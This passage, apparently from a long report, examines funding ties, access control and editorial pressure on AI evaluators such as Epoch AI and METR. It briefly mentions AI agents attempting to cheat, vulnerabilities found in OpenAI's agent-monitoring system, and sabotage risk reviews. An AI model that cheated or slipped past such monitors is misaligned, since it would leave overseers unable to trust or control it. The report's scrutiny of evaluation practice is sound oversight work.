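Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI independently assess o3. This was wrong, or at least irrelevant, because Epoch AI could test the model once OpenAI had released it. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI reported that the released o3 scored about 10%, less than half the score OpenAI had announced in December.

Several things had changed between the two tests. According to Dataconomy (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the figure of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". With these settings, the model does a lot of computing on each problem, for instance by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. The model OpenAI tested in December was also a prerelease version, while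 the one it later sold was "tuned for chat/product use", as quoted by Dataconomy.

The set of problems had also changed, from 180 in the version of FrontierMath that OpenAI used to 290 in the later version that Epoch AI used. This cannot easily account for the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180, and o3 had failed all 110 additional problems, its score would have fallen to about 16%. Differences in computing power, the scaffold or the model itself probably explain the rest.

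When ARC Prize tested the same prerelease model on its own puzzles in December 2024, the model scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with the limits lifted. The relative gap appears to have been larger on FrontierMath. The results OpenAI published that December included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10%, so the company had not hidden it, but its announcement gave the higher figure, next to a previous record of 2%.

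None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access to the problems. A model that had memorised 250 solutions would have scored far above 10%. But nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the 25% figure, since Epoch AI had no part in that test and the version it could buy in April was a different model. Epoch AI did publish a result that embarrassed its client. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) also reports that OpenAI's models took the top three places in the April results.

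### Whether Epoch AI kept its promises

OpenAI had already commissioned a set of still harder problems, later known as Tier 4. Epoch AI announced this in the same January 2025 clarification, about half a year before it released the set. Since then, its benchmark pages have stated that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which republishes the scores for a general audience, includes this notice word for word.

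The promise to contributors is harder to check, because Epoch AI makes it in private. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, an essay from November 2026, mentions OpenAI's funding, so at least one Tier 4 contributor knew about it by then, but the essay doesn't show when its author found out.

OpenAI still owned the problems after disclosure. When Epoch AI tested Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician in 2026, it typed in the problems and collected the answers itself, and Google's developers could not see the problems or the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, a record at the time, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Its token use was unlimited, whereas Epoch AI's standard tests set a limit, so the score is not directly comparable with earlier ones. Hiding the problems from Google was sensible, but every other developer still takes the test under stricter conditions than OpenAI,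 which paid for it.

OpenAI's contract for a data audit is a more difficult case. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The review is presumably the audit in the list of contracts, though Epoch AI does not explicitly connect the two.

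Correcting a faulty test is good, and errors on this scale had probably distorted the earlier scores more than any favour to OpenAI could have. If a third of the official answers were wrong, for example, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67%. Progress would have seemed to slow as models approached that ceiling, purely because of the errors in the test.

Still, OpenAI had an interest in which problems Epoch AI kept. Epoch AI removed seven of the 50 Tier 4 problems. A model that had solved 20 of the 50, but none of those seven, would have gone from 40% to 47% without getting any better. Epoch AI reported how many problems it corrected and removed, but outsiders can't judge the individual decisions because the problems are secret.

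A smaller correction in January 2026 shows how more detail from Epoch AI helps readers. After it fixed faults in two Tier 4 problems, scores rose only for versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which would look suspicious without an explanation of the procedure. Epoch AI explained that it had regraded existing answers to one problem and run every model that had scored above 10% on the other. These rules treated all developers alike, and the strongest models at the time were the most likely to benefit.

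Coefficient Giving also gave $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. Unless the money went into parts OpenAI does not own, a charity was paying to improve OpenAI's property. Epoch AI's pricing rule is meant to prevent such subsidies.

### A benchmark that Epoch AI owns

FrontierMath: Open Problems has a better structure. It consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there are no answers for a company to look up. Each problem has a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. For example, one problem asks for a polynomial with a certain rare property. No known method can find one, but a computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial has the property.

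Epoch AI disclosed the funding in the first line of *FrontierMath*, its announcement of the pilot, where it thanks Schmidt Sciences for a grant. It sells access to the verifiers to help pay for new problems, and promises to offer that access uniformly and never exclusively. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer by the full launch in July 2026, and Epoch AI alone owns the benchmark. The differences from the 2024 contract are that OpenAI is now one of many possible customers and that anyone reading about the benchmark can find out that it has paid.

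Developers have reason to pay for a verifier because it lets them check thousands of attempts in private. They could also use it in training, rewarding a model whenever the verifier accepts its answer. Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem about any success, and they share the right to publish the solution. Buyers don't have to report failures. If OpenAI solved one problem after 50,000 attempts, the public could hear about the solution without hearing about the 49,999 failures. Epoch AI partly makes up for this by running its own tests on major new models, with four attempts at each problem.

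On the public record, Epoch AI has largely kept its promise of disclosure, and it went further with Open Problems by keeping ownership. But it has not fixed the original FrontierMath, to which OpenAI's exclusive access continued into November 2026, and readers still don't know what any of the contracts were worth.

Epoch AI will need the same openness when it audits other benchmarks. In October 2026 it launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to assess the quality of AI benchmarks, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It will be judging tests that compete with its own, and others that its clients use to advertise their models. The same newsletter announced InnovationEval, a new benchmark of whether frontier AI can automate AI research and development. The answer was "not yet", which is probably not the result a developer trying to impress investors would have wanted.

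### Trackers that live on customers and investors

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI go further than Epoch AI, since they are businesses that sell measurement. Their backers expect a return, so they need customers, and the companies they rank are natural customers.

Artificial Analysis publishes many of its results free and sells the rest. In 2025 it advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter, aimed at "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises". Customers can also buy advice, forecasts of supply and demand for computing power, and custom tests of models and hardware, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. Nat Friedman, who paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Daniel Gross were early investors in Artificial Analysis, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*.

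A bank that subscribes in order to choose the best model has good reason to want accurate scores. The problem is a service that Artificial Analysis offers for product launches, which promises "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". Its customers want their products to look good, and brand assets are of little use to a company whose model has scored badly. An honest seller could still refuse to adjust scores, but it would face pressure to do so, which METR avoids by not accepting fees.

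Contracts can bring in much more money than charities can raise. Arena ranks chatbots by letting users vote between pairs of answers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, about seven times the contributions METR received in 2024. Sacra infers from the rapid growth that the early money came mainly from a small number of frontier developers and large businesses. Arena charges by the amount of testing ordered, so it earns more when a developer runs more evaluations on its platform.

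Vals AI uses private questions to test models on professional work, such as legal research and financial analysis. Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A* that the company had raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Vals AI had previously raised $5 million from investors including Sequoia Capital, according to Sacra. Venture funds often invest across a whole industry, so an evaluator's owners may also own shares in the companies it evaluates.

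Businesses use Vals AI to choose models and to compare their own AI products with the best available. Vals AI also sells a tool that turns a company's code into a custom programming test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results when releasing models, which gives Vals AI free advertising and a reason to stay on good terms with them. Krishnan reports that revenue had already grown to eight times the total for 2025, but does not give the amount or the developers' share of it. That share matters more than the growth, because offending a developer would put little revenue at risk if businesses choosing models provided 95% of it, but far more if developers provided half.

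*Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the investors' case that buyers in every large market eventually need an independent scorekeeper. It compares Vals AI to auditors and to the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P. The comparison is less reassuring than intended, because companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies to rate them, and many people blame that arrangement for the generous ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

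Vals AI has also started measuring acceleration in AI progress. Alongside its funding round, it released an RSI Index (RSI presumably stands for recursive self-improvement) made with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, much of it to AI developers. CoreWeave has a commercial interest in the index's results, because its business benefits when people expect AI to advance quickly and to need more chips.

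## The objection from shared donors and personal networks

METR's refusal of company money and Epoch AI's disclosure of its contracts both deal with payments from developers. Some critics think personal and philanthropic ties are a bigger problem. An organisation could refuse all money from Anthropic and still have donors who own Anthropic shares, a founder who once worked with Anthropic's leaders, and researchers whose friends work there.

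The objection is that evaluators could be biased towards an AI company even if everyone involved is honest. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members concluded years ago that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of them became very rich by joining AI companies or investing early, and now give part of that wealth to non-profits that work on AI risk, including the ones that assess the companies. The donors don't need to instruct the evaluators, who already share their views about which dangers matter and perhaps about which company is the most responsible. Evaluators could also lose friends and future jobs if they were harsh on that company.

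This can happen on a large scale. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves, so it could truthfully have said that no AI developer funded it, even though 38% of its revenue came from people who worked for two of them. METR's rules would forbid those donations, but not gifts from a developer's investors.

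### The claims about METR

The New York Post and David Sacks raised this objection against METR in September 2026, when Amodei proposed it as an embedded evaluator. They pointed to staff relationships, ties to effective altruism, Paul Christiano's links to Amodei and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and funding linked to Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who both invested in Anthropic.

Christiano and Amodei worked together at OpenAI before Christiano ran ARC, the research centre where METR began. In September 2023, Anthropic named Christiano as one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no Anthropic shares but help choose the company's board. METR did not become a separate charity until that December, so for about three months the head of its parent organisation also had a say in who governed Anthropic. This was a real conflict of interest, but Christiano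 left the trust in 2024 to work for the US government's AI safety institute, so the conflict is weak evidence about METR's work in 2026.

Christiano's newer link is to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that he recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and is married to one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The marriage supports the broader claim that the evaluators and the evaluated are very close, but not the claim that METR is biased towards Anthropic, since any effect on the investigation would presumably have favoured OpenAI.

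The claims about staff and effective altruism are also broadly right. METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its main funders have links to effective altruism, as the Argentine news site El Destape reports. But METR's other donors include the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts, two large American charities much older than the movement. A donor who worries about AI catastrophe also does not necessarily gain when Anthropic does well. The claims about Moskovitz and Tallinn are more serious because they concern money.

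### Donors who own Anthropic shares

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR acknowledges in its list of supporters. METR has therefore almost certainly benefited from donations by a major Anthropic investor. It doesn't say how much it received this way, so outsiders can't tell whether losing the money would matter.

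The Substack writer Kevin Bass made the strongest version of the Moskovitz claim in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. Bass (2026) argued that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success, because Moskovitz's Good Ventures Foundation owns more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and funds most of the organisations around METR. He concluded that the evaluator "is on Anthropic's payroll". Some of the argument's three steps are better supported than others.

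Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, according to Protos, which did not verify Bass's claims. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's $965 billion valuation in May 2026, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is close to the maximum implied by Forbes's estimate.

Bass also says that the stock makes up most of the foundation's portfolio, which is harder to confirm. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic. If that total included the stake at its earlier estimated value of $500 million, and nothing else changed, revaluing the stake at $7.7 billion would make it about 45% of the portfolio. If the total already included the stake at $7.7 billion, the share would be about 76%.

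The step from the foundation to METR is the weakest. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, which distributes much of Moskovitz's money, appears on METR's list of supporters. The list is incomplete, since it ends with "many others", and it includes pooled funds that could contain money from almost anyone. Some indirect support is possible, but it would fall far short of Bass's claim about a payroll, which the public record does not support.

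His argument fits Epoch AI much better than METR, since nearly all of Epoch's donations with stated amounts came from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the Anthropic shares did not literally go to his organisation, but Good Ventures is its founding partner and main funder. One of Berger's critics added that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic.

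Even Epoch AI, though, depends only slightly on Anthropic's share price. Its largest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, equals about 0.3% of a $7.7 billion stake. If Anthropic lost 90% of its value, the stake would still be worth more than thirty times that grant, and the foundation has billions in other assets. Epoch AI has much more reason to care whether Coefficient Giving's staff find its work useful than whether Anthropic's valuation rises.

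Epoch AI has other donors with an interest in the industry. Tallinn has supported it directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an investment fund focused on AI, paid for a pilot of a new benchmark.

A developer can also invest in an evaluator. In April 2025, Anthropic bought a stake in Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that if Anthropic still holds the stake, the AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug company may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

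### METR's reply

METR's main answer is that it refuses money from frontier developers and their employees. A spokesperson also told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the Hugging Face investigation had concluded. The dates fit, since METR published its findings on 26 August and Axios reported the appointment on 9 September. But people usually discuss a board seat before they accept it, and the spokesperson did not say when those discussions began.

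In 2022, Coefficient Giving made a grant to ARC, which METR was then part of. METR says this grant was kept separate from its work, but that only partly answers the objection, because a grant for ARC's other research could have freed money for evaluations. Still, a four-year-old grant to an organisation that METR has since left gives the donor little influence over METR today.

The usual defence of personal ties comes more from AI companies and safety officials than from METR. They say that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true and explain why the ties exist, but they do not show that the ties are harmless. Medical specialists also tend to know one another, so medical journals make authors declare their interests.

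### Former employers, future employers and shares

Scientific journals usually require authors to declare recent ties as well as current ones. The journal PNAS, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission. AEF-1 covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer, or a direct competitor, at the time of the evaluation.

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, where he worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others. According to Bak-Coleman, the AEF-1 checklist in that report does not mention his earlier job. METR seems to have answered the checklist's question correctly, but a reader would have had to look elsewhere to learn of the connection. Similarly, a researcher who had advised OpenAI on persuasion, and whom OpenAI credited as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o.

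A future job may matter more than a past one, because the evaluator still has something to gain. Bak-Coleman found that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this itself, to its credit. But someone hoping for an offer may be tempted to favour the company when a finding could go either way, and removing that person would have protected the assessment better than a disclosure at the end.

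Former employees may also keep shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that people who leave AI companies usually cannot sell their equity for some time, so even an evaluator who wants to sell may be unable to. These shares can create a much more direct interest than a donor's investment does. If a researcher owned $2 million of a developer's shares, a 1% fall in the company's value would cost them $20,000, but would barely affect METR's income. The evaluator Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), says it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of evaluations of that company.

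Former employees are not always friendly to the company they left. Some leave because they think it is reckless, and may then be too quick to believe the worst about it. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR, but the move could reflect loyalty to Anthropic, disillusionment with it or a better job offer.

### Trackers that seem too close to industry

Bass complains that METR shares its funders with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and other organisations in what he calls an "AI Doom Machine", which he accuses of exaggerating the danger of AI. Many people who worry about AI risk make the opposite complaint, that trackers help the industry they measure, and their best example is Mechanize.

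Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI and announced the start-up in April 2025. It said it aimed to automate the whole economy, and it builds simulated work environments in which developers can train AI agents. Its early investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the pilot of FrontierMath, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. People who had seen Epoch AI as a neutral observer, or as an ally in making AI safer, got the impression that some of its senior staff had been learning how to speed AI up.

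The skills carry over, since someone who has spent years finding tasks that AI models fail at knows a lot about which training environments a developer might buy. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI, including the mathematics benchmark it built with OpenAI. It describes itself as neutral on AI progress, with a staff split over whether advancing AI will be good for the world.

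But the founding of Mechanize doesn't show that its founders' earlier research was biased, and it isn't obvious which way any bias would have gone. Forecasts of rapid automation help such a company attract investors, but reports that current models are bad at office work help it sell training environments.

Mechanize is also evidence against the theory that donors control what trackers think. Coefficient Giving has spent heavily on reducing AI risk, and it was Epoch AI's biggest supporter while all three of Mechanize's founders worked there. If its money had made everyone at Epoch AI share its worries about AI, the three would probably not have left to start a company that aims to automate the economy as fast as possible.

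### Three ways a tie could affect the published record

A tie gives someone a possible reason to change a finding. To show that the finding did change, a critic needs a result that would have been unlikely without the tie. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a tracker's ties bias it towards reporting acceleration, and the tracker then reports acceleration. If a biased tracker would do so 90% of the time and an unbiased one 60% of the time, the chance that this tracker is biased rises only to 27%. The report is weak evidence of bias because an unbiased tracker would probably have reported acceleration too.

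Critics often run together fear of losing support, choice of questions and shared beliefs, which would each leave different traces.

**Fear of losing support** would make findings depend on who could withdraw money, a job or goodwill. If it affected METR, METR would be gentler with a developer its donors had invested in than with that developer's rivals. Comparing METR's results with those of Artificial Analysis, which has different backers, would be one check. If METR repeatedly rated Claude models higher than Artificial Analysis did, but agreed with it about OpenAI's and Google's models, that would be suspicious but not conclusive, because Claude might really be better at the long tasks METR uses.

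There is little sign of this fear in the record so far. In October 2026, about six weeks after Christiano's appointment became public, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. A group afraid of offending OpenAI would have had good reason to play down the findings. But OpenAI had let them look for weaknesses, so finding some was unlikely to end the relationship.

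METR's November assessment of Anthropic is harder to interpret. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This was alarming to people worried about safety and probably good news for investors, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A donor who owned Anthropic stock and feared AI could have welcomed the finding for both reasons. But critics cannot count alarming reports as hype and reassuring ones as favours to Anthropic, because then any result would confirm their suspicion.

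**Choice of questions** can bias the overall picture even if every published number is correct. Donors who fear that people will lose control of AI will fund research on that danger, and other harms will get less attention. This bias would appear as a pattern in the topics studied, and checking the published work for errors would not reveal it. METR's output fits this pattern. Its updates from early October to early November 2026 covered misbehaving AI systems, the monitoring of AI agents, and the automation of AI research, but none covered jobs, privacy or discrimination.

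METR is open about this narrow focus, describing its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. The focus would mislead only someone who treated METR's work as a survey of everything that could go wrong with AI. It would be much more worrying if METR suppressed projects, for example by dropping a study because early results suggested that progress was slowing. Outsiders could detect this only if METR announced its studies before it knew the results. METR's trial of AI coding tools is some evidence against such suppression, because METR published a result that was unflattering to the tools.

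Shared beliefs would affect an organisation's judgement even if it had no donors to please. If nearly everyone at METR expected AI to advance quickly, they might look hard for mistakes in a result that showed a slowdown and accept one that showed acceleration. The errors would then be biased in the same direction for every developer. Changing funders would not help, but hiring sceptics or letting them reanalyse the data might.

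Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions in November matched his own. People from the same circle would be likely to agree, but so would any two competent groups looking at the same facts. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and this helps its case. METR's founder, Barnes, also doesn't seem inclined to take Anthropic's word for things. When someone argued online that Anthropic had no incentive to lie about its Mythos model, Barnes replied that there was "an obvious commercial incentive to play up the capabilities of your models".

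Readers are most likely to underestimate the effect of shared beliefs when several trackers agree. METR and Epoch AI publish separate measurements, but they worked together on a software engineering benchmark in 2025, have both benefited from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and hire from the same small field. If both report that progress is speeding up, that is stronger evidence than one report alone, but weaker than if the second report came from people with different training, donors and expectations.

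## The objection from control of access and publication

A tracking organisation can turn down donors whose investments appear to create a conflict of interest, and it can require its staff to sell their shares. But it can get access to an unreleased model only from the company that trained it. That company chooses its assessor, decides what the assessor sees, and can decline to invite the assessor again without giving a reason. Some critics think this dependence matters most, because it affects evaluators that have never taken money from the industry as well as those that rely on its fees.

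*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that developers largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what becomes public, because they hold the data, logs and models that evaluators need. Outside evaluators get access when a company volunteers it or commissions the work, and either way the company sets the terms. METR avoids being commissioned by refusing fees, but it still has to wait for companies to volunteer. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they presumably want evaluators to have more power, but their description of the current arrangements is hard to dispute.

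In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, presumably UK AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). On the day of that report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation, presumably METR, that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but even a government body with its own engineers could not insist on testing the model, because developers work with it voluntarily.

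### Structural capture

A company can influence its evaluators without censoring anyone, when researchers avoid unwelcome findings because they fear losing access. Meredith Whittaker described this problem, which is called structural capture. It is structural because any evaluator that depends on the company for access would face the same pressure.

Suppose an evaluator expects to assess a developer's next ten models. In its draft report, it could write that the developer's safeguards have "serious gaps" or "room for improvement", and the evidence would support either phrase. It thinks the blunter phrase would raise the chance of losing all ten assessments from 5% to 15%, which means losing one more assessment on average. The evaluator could sincerely decide that this assessment is worth more to the public than blunter wording. The developer would have done nothing to cause that decision,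 and may never have intended to punish anyone.

The public record could also become too favourable even if evaluators never softened their findings. Suppose a developer works with six honest evaluators and invites back only the three most lenient. Each still reports what it believes, but the average published verdict is now more favourable. Checking the evaluators for dishonesty would not reveal the problem.

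Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority that people often confuse when they call an evaluator independent. Design authority is control over the evaluation, including what it tests, how it scores the results and who writes the findings. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the evaluation needs. An evaluator has full infrastructure authority only if nobody can withdraw those resources at will.

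Adan and colleagues did not classify METR, but the distinction fits it well. METR writes its own tasks and decides how to score them, so it has design authority over its time horizons. But it depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Its work on those models resembles the African projects that the paper calls "dependent innovation", whose teams led the design but could not run or sustain them without infrastructure that others controlled.

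Design authority also has two levels. Someone with framework authority decides what counts as harm and how to analyse the results, while someone with content authority contributes tasks or data within those rules. METR has less framework authority when it reviews a developer's own risk report than when it measures time horizons. When METR reviews Anthropic's report, Anthropic has already decided which risks to discuss and how to argue about them, although METR can say that the argument is weak or incomplete.

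### What the terms allowed from 2023 to 2026

The terms have become much more favourable to evaluators since METR's first work with developers. The table compares the main arrangements, including the three access tiers Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator could see | What the company could keep out | What readers could learn about omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
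| METR's pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | The models, with less access than METR needed | All of METR's findings | Only what the company allowed |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026 | Unredacted reports and other internal material | Passages in the public version of Anthropic's report | METR's comments on the redactions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence from four companies | Non-public evidence | A general statement, with exceptions noted in the report |
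| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI's internal records, over six days | Non-public information | A statement about whether redactions affected the conclusions |
| Anthropic's first tier, October 2026 | Material for a narrow investigation | The whole report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second tier, October 2026 | More internal information | Specific details | The evaluator's public objections to redactions |
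| Anthropic's third tier, October 2026 | Systems roughly like those its risk teams use | Narrowly defined details | The evaluator's public objections to redactions |

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had done informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and no formal expectation that the work would affect decisions about release. If METR had found something alarming in 2023, it would have needed the company's permission to say so, so its silence at the time was not evidence that the models were safe.

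By 2025, METR was publishing its own reports on new models and explaining what it had left out. When readers asked about the redactions in its GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato replied for METR on the forum LessWrong that it had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI. He said none of this affected the conclusions. Such a list is more useful than a promise that nothing important is missing, because readers can consider for themselves whether material of that kind might have mattered.

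METR was better able to judge redactions when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could tell exactly what the public would not see. Anthropic also shared an unredacted report for *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR received it on 3 March and nine days later published its review, which covered both the redactions and the argument.

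METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) is the best evidence against the theory that evaluators have to be lenient to keep their access. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In September, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and in October Anthropic gave it much deeper access than before.

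Anthropic therefore did not drop METR for being critical. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and dropping it after a bad review would have looked very bad. A small, little-known firm would have less protection, because few people would notice if its invitations stopped.

### Approving the evidence for a finding

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* involved a harder compromise because four rival companies took part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR says it wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they "had no editorial control".

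This protects METR's conclusions better than its evidence, so a company with no power over the conclusions can still make them less convincing. Suppose METR finds that a company's monitoring misses 40% of its agents' attempts to cheat, and the company won't let it publish the figure. METR can still write that the monitoring is inadequate, but readers have to take its word for it, and the company can call the conclusion vague.

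As a safeguard, METR told readers that, except where the report said otherwise, no company had removed additional information important to METR's conclusions. If that is accurate, the approval right did little damage in this case. But readers can't check it, because only METR and the companies know what was removed.

The clearest sign of structural capture is in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two non-profits stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after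 future incidents had influenced their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting.

This is very close to what Whittaker described. No one had to threaten METR or Redwood, and they may well have been right that a harsher report would have made the next company refuse access. Reuters describes their concern as covering all developers, so it could have affected a report on a company they never expected to work with again. They deserve credit for the admission, but readers still don't know which sentences would have been different without this concern.

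METR and Redwood's experience at OpenAI shows why it matters who controls the records. They planned to spend two days there, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original schedule, they could have written an honest report from incomplete records.

### When an evaluator has to stay silent

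METR also tells its own staff, in its confidentiality policy, not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. They may repeat a published result, for example that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tests. Except in official communications, they should avoid saying that a company is nowhere near having a particular capability, because listeners might infer what METR has seen.

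METR gives each non-public model an animal codename and lets only the researchers evaluating it see its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that handles several rivals' secrets, and developers would probably refuse it access without them.

But the rules also hide decisions about access. METR warns its staff that confirming they don't have access to something is an easy mistake, because it gives away information by exclusion. If a developer gave METR access to four models in a row and then withheld the fifth, staff couldn't casually mention it. METR could announce it officially, but otherwise a reader who saw no report on the new model would not know whether METR had been refused, had been too busy or was still working on it.

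A missing report is a bigger problem for measuring acceleration than for assessing one model. Outsiders would underestimate the recent rate of progress if developers withheld the most improved models, and overestimate it if they withheld the disappointing ones, even if every published measurement were accurate. METR can fill some of these gaps by testing models after release, but not for models that a company uses only internally.

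### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have softened, according to one person.

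Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have wanted to put pressure on the companies. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But for new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. This confirms part of what the sources alleged, because Anthropic could stop a report by withholding approval.

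OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions. How much this right to redact restricts an evaluator depends on who decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and noted that developers already use such language in some of their contracts. If the developer can classify almost anything as confidential, that clause could work much like a veto.

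METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a second Reuters report. Timely publication matters because a developer that can't stop a critical report may still gain from delaying it until after a product launch or a share sale. By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed the September letter on evaluators' independence, which also called for protection from retaliation.

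Anthropic announced its three tiers the next day. METR is in the third, and its six embedded employees received company hardware and office space as well as access to internal systems. Anthropic promised not to veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can still require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

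These terms are far better for METR than the agreements of 2023. But no outside body settles disagreements over redactions. METR could write that a missing passage was essential to its conclusion, and Anthropic could still leave the passage out. The right to object works by embarrassing the company, so it is strongest when the evaluator is well known enough for journalists to report the dispute.

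The first tier is much weaker, because its evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio has this status while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, although it had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Freedom to publish is one of Anthropic's four requirements for outside evaluators, and the first tier does not seem to meet it.

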